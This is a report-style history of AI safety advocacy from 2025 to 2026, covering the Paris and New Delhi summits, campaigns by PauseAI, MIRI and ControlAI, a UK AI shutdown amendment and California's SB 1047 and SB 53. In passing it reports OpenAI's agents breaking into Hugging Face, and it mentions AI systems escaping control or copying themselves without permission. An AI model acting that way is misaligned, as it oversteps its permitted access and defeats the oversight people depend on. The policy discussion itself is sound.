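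Safety organisations held their own events around the Paris summit. Imane Bello, a lawyer, led work on the summit at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which invited experts to a series of breakfast talks in the city. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a new body led by Stuart Russell, held its first conference on 6 and 7 February at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Speakers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. AI Safety Connect, a new forum co-founded by Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society, met just before the leaders arrived.

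These events came too late to have much influence on the summit's statement, because the European Union's member states had approved it by the evening of 6 February. They were more useful for meeting officials who would still be in their posts at the next summit.

### The Paris statement and the two refusals

According to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *International AI Safety Summits*, 58 countries signed the Paris statement, including China and India. The United States and Britain did not sign.

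The American government warned that regulation could slow innovation, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. Vice-President J.D. Vance told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The British government gave almost the opposite reason for not signing the Paris statement. It said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not properly address the harder questions of national security. Some commentators suspected that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington, which Downing Street denied. Britain's stated reason is less convincing because it signed the New Delhi text a year later, even though that text contained no more on national security.

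Dario Amodei of Anthropic called Paris a "missed opportunity" and asked for more urgency next time. He thought AI might match a country of geniuses by 2026 or 2027 and wanted governments to prepare for the security risks and economic upheaval. Bengio, who had just finished editing the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park, also thought the summit had missed its chance, since the scientific evidence warranted leaders taking the risks far more seriously. Amodei has a commercial interest in telling governments that his products will soon be extremely powerful, but Bengio does not.

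People who wanted a broader agenda had more to like. France helped launch Current AI, a fund for public-interest projects, with an initial $400 million. According to the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), the public-interest theme gave civil society groups room to imagine alternatives to an AI industry run by a few companies. But many of these groups argued that the effort would fail unless governments also addressed competition.

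Some work on safety continued outside the main statement. The OECD introduced a system for AI developers to report how they manage risks, based on a code of conduct the G7 agreed in 2023. Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a joint body for international work on AI safety. The deadline for the Seoul safety frameworks also fell at the summit. According to a watchdog count that the ITU cites, six of the original 16 companies had fully met it, four had partly met it, and six had fallen short.

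### A plan to rebuild the series

On 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues published their memo on the future of the series. It was too late to affect Paris and was meant for the governments that would run later summits. Velasco and colleagues thought the series had worked so far because a few heads of government had put effort into it, and that this was a fragile basis for something meant to last. The memo divides the design of a summit into five elements.

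| Element | Arrangement before Paris | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | No fixed procedure | Leading AI countries bid and vote two years ahead, with regions taking turns |
| Secretariat | The host, with a small working group | A small core team that stays on from one summit to the next |
| Participants | The host decides | Two tracks, one of them with a fixed core membership |
| Agenda | The host decides | The previous, current and next hosts plan together, using a roadmap for several years |
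| Frequency | About every six months | Every year, with a technical meeting in between |

The memo also recommends regular contact with the United Nations and with the network of AI safety institutes.

The two tracks were the most important part. Track 1 would deal only with the governance of advanced AI, and any political declaration would focus on it. Track 2 would cover how AI could serve the public, with a wider range of countries and an agenda set by the host. The split was meant to let a host like France discuss culture and work without pushing frontier AI aside. Velasco and colleagues worried that a broad agenda would draw the summits into older arguments, such as how to regulate social media, and bring in many more technology companies.

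Membership of Track 1 would depend on factors such as a country's AI capabilities, experts and regulations, and whether it had legal authority over a leading developer. The memo lists 15 countries and the European Union as likely members. The list includes China, India and the United Arab Emirates but no African or Latin American countries, although Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Chile had all attended the Bletchley Park summit. The leading AI companies would also join Track 1, perhaps as observers. The memo does not reserve places in Track 1 for civil society.

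There is a good argument for a small group, because few governments can tell a frontier developer what to do. Velasco and colleagues admitted that such a group would look exclusive, that the countries involved would have to give up some control, and that too many rules might drive away the leaders whose interest kept the series going.

The list of authors shows how close safety organisations had come to the people who ran the summits. One author, Henry de Zoete, had been the British prime minister's adviser on AI until July 2024. He led the preparations for Bletchley Park, helped set up the British safety institute and was one of Britain's chief negotiators for Seoul. Nine of his 29 co-authors worked for AI safety organisations.

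| Where the 30 authors worked | Number | Which |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisations | 9 | Centre for the Governance of AI (3), Concordia AI (2), French Center for AI Safety, Future of Life Institute, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Simon Institute |
| Companies | 3 | Google DeepMind (2), PRISM Eval |
| Universities, research institutes and think tanks | 18 | Mostly Oxford; also Cambridge, Mila, Tsinghua and others |

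The table lists Ben Garfinkel under the Centre for the Governance of AI, which he directs, although the memo lists him under Oxford. Miailhe appears under PRISM Eval, a company that tests AI models, but he also chaired The Future Society. Three authors worked at Chinese institutes or universities, and two more at Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing.

No author came from a trade union or a digital-rights group, and none listed an institution in India, Africa or Latin America. The memo calls for more voices from poorer countries but places most of them in Track 2. Some of the 30 authors probably disagreed with parts of it, as the memo notes. Still, an official planning the next summit could have taken it for the shared view of the organisers of the first two summits and the safety organisations that had advised them.

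### Private access in New Delhi

Some of the same people then tried to influence India's plans. In November 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), where de Zoete and several of his co-authors worked, held a closed-door meeting in New Delhi with two Indian think tanks. The Indian technology ministry made it an official pre-summit event. The guests included Abhishek Singh, the head of the government's AI programme; Ajay Sood, India's principal scientific adviser; Russell; and staff from Britain's AI institute, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

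The three panels covered international governance and safety, social good, and the future of work. The organisers expected the findings to feed into the summit's official outputs. De Zoete and Robert Trager, the initiative's director, also met senior officials separately and had informal dinners with members of parliament and business people.

Few outside groups could expect better access, but any effect on the declaration is hard to find. The organisers may have influenced speeches or later cooperation instead. The Oxford group called itself a neutral scientific voice, so it might not have pressed for particular wording. Other organisations relied more on public pressure in 2025, calling for international red lines and a ban on superintelligence.

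### The declaration before and after the summit

On 10 February 2026, six days before the New Delhi summit began, the Council of the European Union sent member states a revised draft of the declaration. Its passage on "Secure and Trusted AI" is identical to the one in the adopted text, which India's embassy in Belgrade published with a list of endorsers. The rest is almost unchanged, apart from corrected spelling and grammar.

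The passage calls security in AI systems important and recognises "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks. It also welcomes the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, tests and advice. Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, it does not mention the most capable models or the harm they might do.

On 13 February, three days before the summit opened in New Delhi, the Council of the European Union circulated the text that the European Commission was to endorse on the EU's behalf. The wording did not change at the summit, so campaigners who went there hoping to add a sentence about frontier AI were too late. Governments may have argued about safety before the draft was circulated, since it was already a revision.

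Brookings points out that the declaration still addresses safety, calling secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational" to trust. That wording covers a hospital system that works reliably or a chatbot that resists hackers, but it does not mention the fear of losing control of AI.

The speeches were less guarded. Vaishnaw told the opening session that countries must find collective solutions for reducing the risks, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Kapoor's *India AI summit* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for responsible governance frameworks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away and proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Mark Brakel of FLI told Nolan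 that people in the corridors discussed everything from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome.

### The companies' new promises

AI companies also made two voluntary promises in New Delhi. The first was to publish anonymous, combined data on how people use their products, to help governments understand AI's effects on jobs and skills. The second was to improve the testing of models in languages and cultures that existing tests cover poorly.

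*Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls the New Delhi commitments a retreat from the Seoul ones, which dealt with severe risks. That is right about their content, but a company can keep the New Delhi commitments without deciding for itself what counts as an intolerable risk. Testing in more languages also has some safety value, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Tamil. Russell told Nolan it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

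### Why the number of signatories varies

The published counts range from 86 to 92, mainly because some include international organisations and some were published before the last countries signed. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) quotes Vaishnaw's figure on 21 February of 86 countries and two international organisations, 88 in total. The two organisations were the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. According to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala signed over the next three days, bringing the total to 91.

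The embassy's list has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not the other two latecomers. Global Government Forum's count of 89 countries and the EU leaves out the agricultural fund. The Indian foreign ministry's list later reached 92 names.

The late signatures also suggest why the declaration came out on Saturday rather than Friday. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, reports that on Friday Vaishnaw was expecting at least 70 signatories. The wording was settled, so the organisers probably used the extra day to gather more signatures.

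The United States signed the New Delhi declaration, a year after refusing to sign the one in Paris. Brookings sees this as a possible sign of openness to voluntary cooperation, but a simpler explanation is that the text required nothing of its signatories. On the Friday, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, had told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

### What safety groups did at the summit

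Alanoca and Okolo observed that, as the official summits moved away from safety and ethics, events outside the main programme became more formal meeting places for the safety and ethics communities. Their examples include AI Safety Connect, which returned in New Delhi, and a convention on 17 February organised by the Global Network Initiative and its partner in Delhi. The convention drew more than 400 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments. The Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI February 17 Agenda* lists one workshop on international leadership in AI safety and security, and another on what safety means in different settings.

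The Future Society also took part in discussions about safety and testing. Brookings reports that participants in such sessions repeatedly raised the problem that models had become good enough to get nearly full marks on existing tests, so the results were of little use for judging what else the models could do. Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report, which gave safety researchers a place in the official discussion that did not depend on the declaration.

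Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, held a session in the official programme about monitoring AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, gave a keynote. At Paris, the organisation had identified a gap in policy on how outsiders should check AI systems. It spent the following year on a report, which it released in New Delhi. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum* also describes its commitment to track whether governments and companies keep the promises from all four summits.

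People in the safety field also adapted their arguments. Much of the talk in New Delhi was about "middle powers", countries such as India and Canada that feared depending on American or Chinese AI, especially after President Trump's threats to take Greenland. Bengio told Nolan that such countries should prepare a "Plan B" in case a partner proved untrustworthy, so that no single country could use AI to dominate the rest. Governments that found talk of extinction far-fetched could accept this argument more easily.

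### The complaint of exclusion

The strongest complaints in New Delhi came from human-rights and digital-rights groups. Amnesty International's *India’s AI Impact Summit Fails to Rein in Destructive Practices* (2026) called the involvement of civil society and affected communities "woefully absent from the start". Amnesty's own research on India had covered a welfare system in the state of Telangana whose automated decisions, it said, had cut thousands of people off from support with food, income and housing. It accused world leaders of praising India's technology while ignoring such cases.

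Apar Gupta, founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, made the most detailed case. *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026) cites an analysis of the programme's 793 public events. Government bodies helped organise about 40% of them, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35%. Chief executives had a round table with Modi, while labour leaders and human-rights defenders had nothing comparable. A rough search of the main plenary session titles found few mentions of surveillance, discrimination or caste.

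Gupta wrote this the day before the summit opened, so it describes only the planned programme. It also leaves about a quarter of the programme, or nearly 200 events, for everyone else, which is far more than the entire programme at Bletchley Park. His better argument is about rank, since few of the many people who could hold a panel could speak to a head of government.

The clearest case of exclusion came on 19 February, the day Modi spoke. Hickok and colleagues report that civil society was not allowed to attend that day, when heads of state and senior executives were present. Perrigo writes that the organisers restricted entry at short notice, apparently for security. The hall was more than half empty when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic spoke, so the organisers had seats to spare.

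The summit's dates were also an obstacle, since they coincided with Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan. The only all-women panel came in the last session of the last day, in a distant room, where Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, complained about the exclusion. University researchers had a similar grievance. Nadesalingam, in *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, counted around 150 academics and many hundreds of people from industry.

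Amnesty's wording is too strong if it means that such groups were absent. Access Now, an international digital-rights group, co-organised a session on AI and cybersecurity at the summit, and the Indian government had set up expert working groups and accredited civil-society events. Hickok and colleagues, who organised one of the largest of these events, say more accurately that governments now invite civil society to speak but rarely let it help set the agenda or write the outcome. The same was true of the safety organisations, although they had previously been treated better.

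Some critics questioned whether to keep attending the summits. Before the summit, the AI Now Institute had asked whether civil society should engage at all, when it could fight the industry more effectively in national politics or over individual data centres. Afterwards, its *Reframing Impact Beyond Impact Lingo* (2026) concluded that the summit had put spectacle before meaningful impact, and that companies had turned words such as "democratization" and "sovereignty" into sales pitches.

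### The hosts' case

India's organisers could answer that their summit was more open than any before it. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the technology ministry, told Brookings that they had deliberately let the public in so that more people could hear the leading thinkers in AI. Estimates of attendance range from 250,000 registrations to 600,000 participants. Even the lowest is more than a thousand times the attendance at the invitation-only Bletchley Park summit.

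More countries took part too. The embassy's list of endorsers includes 12 African countries, compared with three at Bletchley Park. It also includes 12 countries from Latin America and the Caribbean, counting the late signatures of Costa Rica and Guatemala, compared with two at Bletchley Park. Some of this increase would have happened under any agenda, because India invited countries that Britain had not. But a government with no frontier developer had more reason to send a minister to discuss health care, farming and languages than to discuss danger thresholds.

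Several people with no stake in the Indian government's success agreed with part of this. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs a company that audits AI systems, told Perrigo that no credible summit in the West would have used India's slogan, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and that she liked that it made welfare a serious subject. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), by a researcher at an American think tank, calls the emphasis on health, farming and education a useful corrective to a debate focused too narrowly on existential risk and corporate competition. It also criticises the lack of enforceable safety standards and the limited representation of workers.

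Anton Leicht told Perrigo that the United States and, to a lesser extent, China build nearly all frontier AI, so they don't need the rest of the world's agreement. This is the main reason to doubt that more countries meant more influence. If he is right, a declaration with 92 endorsers affects frontier AI no more than one with 29. India would answer that most people will encounter AI as users, and that their governments can influence how they use it.

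The wider membership also made it harder to agree on a strong text. Velasco and colleagues had warned that a summit open to every country risked "watered-down outcomes". India probably could not have got a strong text anyway, given the American position, but it also needed words that Iran, Israel, Russia and Ukraine could all accept.

### What became of the reform plan

Governments followed very little of the advice. In a July 2026 follow-up, Velasco and colleagues found that the series still had informal governance, host-driven agendas and an improvised secretariat. They again recommended two tracks, a lasting secretariat, joint planning and technical meetings between summits.

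The choice of hosts followed the plan most closely. By July 2026 governments had announced hosts up to 2028, and the summits had alternated between Europe and Asia. But governments held no bidding or vote, and Switzerland had only 16 months' notice instead of two years. The summits also became roughly annual, which matches the memo, though probably because they had grown too large to organise every six months.

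India adopted none of the advice on participants and agenda. It did not create a core group for frontier AI, and its declaration dropped the topic the memo was meant to protect. The declaration also did not mention the new UN scientific panel on AI or the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. DFRLab found this striking because both were meant to be the main places for international work on the subject.

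Governments put money and political effort into hosting a summit because they want to choose its subject and guests. The plan asked hosts to give up that control, since a committee of former hosts would interfere with their choices. Velasco and colleagues had seen this problem, but their only answer was to ask for political will. De Zoete and his co-authors could easily reach the organisers, but they had nothing to offer India that was worth more to it than control of its own summit.

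Critics from outside the safety field wanted some of the same reforms. Hickok and colleagues also complain that the summit series has no secretariat, no multi-year agenda and nobody to check whether governments keep their promises. But they would use the extra structure to give civil society and poorer countries a say in the agenda, while the reform plan would have given the core seats to leading AI countries and companies.

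## 2023 to mid-2026: campaigns aimed at legislators and the public

AI safety organisations had good access to Indian officials, but this had no visible effect on the New Delhi declaration. Campaign groups think this keeps happening because politicians lose nothing by ignoring experts. They therefore try to find voters who worry about AI and make sure politicians notice them. Hardly anyone in AI safety attempted this before 2023. By mid-2026 the field had organised street protests, employed staff to brief legislators in four countries, gathered more than 100,000 signatures on a petition and played a part in one important American law.

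### PauseAI and the summit protests

In May 2023 Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands. Its first action was a protest by a handful of people outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI's *About Us* also lists its members' protests around the first three government summits: outside Bletchley Park in November 2023, in thirteen countries before the Seoul meeting, and in still more places for Paris, including Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

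PauseAI relied on email for the New Delhi summit. Twelve national groups took part, and supporters sent thousands of messages to representatives in fourteen countries. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, treats the campaign mainly as a successful test of whether the groups could act together. That is a fair measure, because the campaign had little chance of changing the summit. Governments had settled the declaration before the meeting opened, and most of the politicians who got the emails probably had no part in writing it. Like the declarations from the three earlier summits, it does not mention a pause.

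PauseAI gained more from the summits than it contributed to them. As a volunteer group with no offices, it needed a reason for people in different countries to act in the same week, and the summits provided one. PauseAI now has more than fifteen national groups, and about 200 people apply to volunteer each month. The French group has over a hundred paying members and its own staff.

Fournes, a former deep-learning engineer who runs PauseAI, reports that all this cost less than $600,000 over three years. Open Philanthropy alone had granted about $336 million for AI safety by 2023, more than 500 times as much. In June 2026 PauseAI expected its money to run out that October. It wanted $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, and $3.5 million to add staff in several countries and pay for advertising.

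The crowds are also small. PauseAI's biggest march, which it calls the largest AI safety protest so far, drew about 300 people in London in February 2026. They walked from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. Marches over Gaza in the same city have drawn about 300,000.

PauseAI's best claim to a practical result is a 2025 letter to Demis Hassabis, in which 60 politicians recruited by its British group complained about Google DeepMind's safety promises. Reporting on the letter, TIME established that the company had not let Britain's AI Security Institute test its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, though the institute had been asking companies for such access since the Bletchley Park summit.

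Da Rui and Fournes explain PauseAI's place in the field using a theory by Bill Moyer, an American activist who wrote about how social movements succeed. Moyer thought a lasting movement needs people in four roles and tends to stall when one role is missing or crowds out the others.

| Moyer's role | What people in it do | Whom PauseAI puts there |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Understand the problem and make it respectable to worry about | Science educators, experts such as Geoffrey Hinton, and concerned members of the public |
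| Change agent | Organise those people and win over more | PauseAI |
| Reformer | Brief politicians and draft policy | ControlAI, MIRI |
| Rebel | Force the subject onto the agenda through defiance | Groups that draw on general hostility to AI |

Da Rui and Fournes class PauseAI as a change agent in Moyer's scheme, although many people would call it a rebel because it holds protests. They argue that the marches are meant to show how many ordinary people care, which is a change agent's job. They describe the scheme as a rule of thumb, not a law. The scheme is also convenient for an organisation seeking donations, because it makes PauseAI the only group in a role that the movement supposedly can't do without. ControlAI does some of the same work, however, since it also helps members of the public write to politicians.

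### MIRI calls for a halt

In 2020 the leaders of MIRI, the oldest AI safety organisation, concluded that neither their own research nor anyone else's was likely to make superintelligence safe in time. After ChatGPT appeared, they moved much of the institute's effort into explaining the danger to the public. MIRI now writes that its earlier efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that AI development should stop altogether until researchers know how to give a superintelligence the right goals.

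In an essay for TIME in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. MIRI also set up a team to work out how governments could enforce a halt. The team's draft treaty has the United States and China leading a coalition that would limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model.

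MIRI makes this demand because it thinks that extinction is the default outcome if companies build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and that they will build it before safety researchers learn how to make it safe. Someone who accepts both claims will think a scaling policy or a transparency law is far too weak. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at, say, one in twenty might still be alarmed but would probably prefer measures that governments are more likely to adopt.

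### ControlAI in Westminster

ControlAI began as a think tank. In December 2024 its staff started writing to British members of Parliament they had never met. Its method is to contact politicians, brief them on the risk of extinction, and ask them to sign a short statement. Staff then ask them to speak publicly about the subject, and then to act on it in Parliament.

By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, 93 of them in Westminster (split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords) and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to an assessment by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the signatories include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Clement-Jones, who had called the 2023 white paper "toothless exhortation".

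Nearly half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a briefing. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings, so briefings can account for about 80 signatures. The other 45 or so must have signed by email or before a meeting began.

The statement says that Nobel laureates and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also says that superintelligence would endanger national security, and calls for Britain to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. The Labour government had made that promise itself, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy, although the warning about superintelligence went further than any minister had.

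ControlAI's website now calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Just below, it displays the 125 supporters, who had signed up to regulation rather than a ban. In September 2026, ControlAI published a letter asking the prime minister to support a ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers signed it. That is a large share of the original group, but not all of it.

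### Was the campaign unusually efficient?

Lgonza and a co-author call ControlAI's campaign one of the fastest and most efficient in recent British political history. They compare it with eight others, including Zero Hour, which asks politicians to support a bill on climate and nature. They estimate how many staff in each campaign worked on Parliament, so readers can check the claim by dividing each campaign's signatures by its staff time.

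| Campaign | Signatories | Time | Staff working on Parliament | Signatories per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 MPs and peers | 16 months | About 3 | 23 |
| Zero Hour | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the European Union | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |

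On this measure ControlAI did about as well as the People's Pledge and no better than Zero Hour. Adding the 32 devolved politicians raises its figure to 31, but the other campaigns' totals don't include any. ControlAI gathered signatures faster than Zero Hour, with about 70 a year from Westminster against Zero Hour's 45. But the People's Pledge signed up 87 MPs in a year, while ControlAI signed up roughly 35 a year and got the rest of its Westminster signatures from peers, who don't face election.

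The comparison also favours ControlAI because its campaign was shorter. The most sympathetic politicians usually sign first, so sixteen months should produce a higher rate than five and a half years. But ControlAI had a harder task, because it had no contacts in Parliament and its subject was odd. Zero Hour started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, and a majority of the public already wanted a referendum when the People's Pledge began. Getting 93 members of Parliament to sign a warning about superintelligence is an achievement, even if the rate is ordinary.

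The comparison's figure for ControlAI's support, 8.9% of all parliamentarians, seems to be wrong. It is correct only if devolved politicians are counted among the signatories but not among the people who could have signed. Counting only Westminster politicians would give a figure closer to 6.6%.

The assessment ends by recommending ControlAI to donors as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. The evidence can't support that, because the comparison counts staff rather than money, and signatures don't show that the risk has fallen. The Big Ask had the worst rate of the four, yet its supporters got the Climate Change Act. Many of its signatures were also easy to get, since MPs only had to add their names to an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that rarely leads to a debate.

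Lgonza and the co-author disclose their conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft.

Their most useful research may be on ControlAI's opponents. They searched official records from October 2024 to the end of 2025 and found at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and companies or other supporters of the industry, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while all non-industry groups combined had 28.

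The contrast with ControlAI arose partly because its staff chose to target backbenchers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose. Ministers also have ordinary reasons to meet companies that employ people and sell things to the government. But the ratio at the technology department doesn't depend on ControlAI's tactics, and it suggests ministers heard far more about the benefits of AI than about the dangers.

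### The shutdown amendment

ControlAI's first attempt at legislation was an amendment to a cyber security bill. ControlAI helped to draft it, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, tabled it in March 2026. Eleven other MPs backed it, including two Conservatives. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let the government create a power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

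A minister could have used the power only if an important computer network had been compromised, an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and the result threatened a catastrophe, such as large-scale loss of life or the failure of essential services. Data centres would have had to install equipment for a shutdown and practise using it. The minister would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and a company could have gone to the High Court, which could have ordered compensation.

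Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, said the power would also help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligence in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. That is doubtful because the power, as drafted, covers only AI systems available to large numbers of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. It would not cover a model still inside a laboratory. Superintelligence appears only in a clause requiring ministers to report every six months on possible causes of an emergency.

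The Commons debated the amendment with many others on 16 June 2026, and Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records Sobel speaking that day. MPs did not vote on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments they voted on. They rejected all three, then passed the bill.

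Lord Clement-Jones revived the idea in the House of Lords in September, calling it a "vital safety net", ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports. The government refused. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, it argued that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking a model at home would not stop people building or misusing it abroad. That argument holds for most models, which run in other countries, but it is a weaker reason not to have a power over data centres in Britain.

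According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, ministers then tabled their own amendment on 19 October to help the government find out how AI causes cyber security incidents and prevent more of them. Commentators disagree about its reach. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information after somebody loses control of an AI agent and an incident follows. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would let ministers inspect AI developers anywhere in the world and make them test their models. The disagreement is understandable because the government left much of the detail to later regulations. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he replied that he might have to write to her.

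ControlAI can claim to have raised the subject early, but the more direct cause of the new clause was probably the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face that summer by OpenAI's agents. Miller says the break-in is widely seen as the reason for the clause. By then ControlAI had moved on to its own bill to ban superintelligence, which Sobel introduced in September and the government opposed. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that American legislators had also proposed a ban.

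### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

The fullest test of a public campaign for an AI law took place in California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped write it and campaigned for it: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, which works mainly on economic policy.

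SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power to train. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, include a way to shut the model down, and pay for a yearly outside audit. The bill would have barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care.

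The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in the week of the Seoul summit. It then met serious opposition from Google, Meta, OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, and Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher at Stanford. They mainly objected that the bill would drive developers out of California and discourage companies from releasing models for others to adapt, since a developer can't control what other people do with those models. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules.

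Wiener made concessions in August, dropping a proposed new regulator and criminal penalties for lying to it, and limiting when the attorney general could sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for some of these changes, then told the governor that the benefits of the bill probably outweighed its costs. Other supporters included Hinton, Bengio, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies. The state assembly passed the bill by a large majority.

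Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something dangerous, and could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models did the damage. This is a reasonable criticism of a size threshold, but an odd argument for having no rule at all. Newsom also had to consider an industry very important to the state's economy and tax revenue. The campaigners had persuaded both chambers of the legislature, but the companies could still stop the bill by persuading Newsom alone.

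Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice on what to do next. Their report in June 2025 recommended openness about safety practices, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener revised his new bill, SB 53, to follow their recommendations. Encode and the economic campaigners were sponsors again, with the Secure AI Project, a newer safety group, in place of the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

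| Subject | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, law since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish an edited copy | Publish one and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed |
| General duty to take reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
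| Report of a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, more for repeat offences | $1 million for each violation |

The sponsors gave up every provision that could have stopped a release or held a company responsible for a careless one. The maximum fines also shrank. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost, which was $10 million for the cheapest model it covered and ten times the maximum under SB 53. The heaviest duties in SB 53 also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

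In return they got a penalty for companies that break their own safety plans, which the Seoul commitments lacked. Large developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A watchdog can therefore complain that a company has broken the law, and not just a promise, as The Midas Project did over Grok 4.5.

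The failed bill probably helped the later one. Newsom set up his expert group when he vetoed SB 1047, and companies that had spent a summer fighting liability and audits had less reason to fight a transparency law. But as an insider would have predicted at the start, the campaign put enough pressure on California to act, while the experts and the companies largely determined what it did.

While the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, the lawyer for Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, for his private messages about the bill. OpenAI was in a lawsuit with Musk and said it wanted to know whether Musk was paying its critics. Calvin said he was not, and called the subpoena intimidation. A large company can absorb such legal costs much more easily than a small non-profit.

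### The joint statements of 2025 and 2026

Between September 2025 and March 2026, campaigners published three joint statements, each with a broader range of supporters than the open letters of 2023. The first, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, appeared on 22 September 2025 during the annual meeting of the United Nations General Assembly. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley wrote it. More than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel laureates and some senior staff at AI companies.

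They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, and to enforce the agreement. The call did not specify these red lines, though the organisers suggested examples, such as putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons or letting it copy itself without human permission. Leaving the list open made the call easier to sign, but it gave governments only fifteen months to do the hardest part, agreeing on what the red lines should be.

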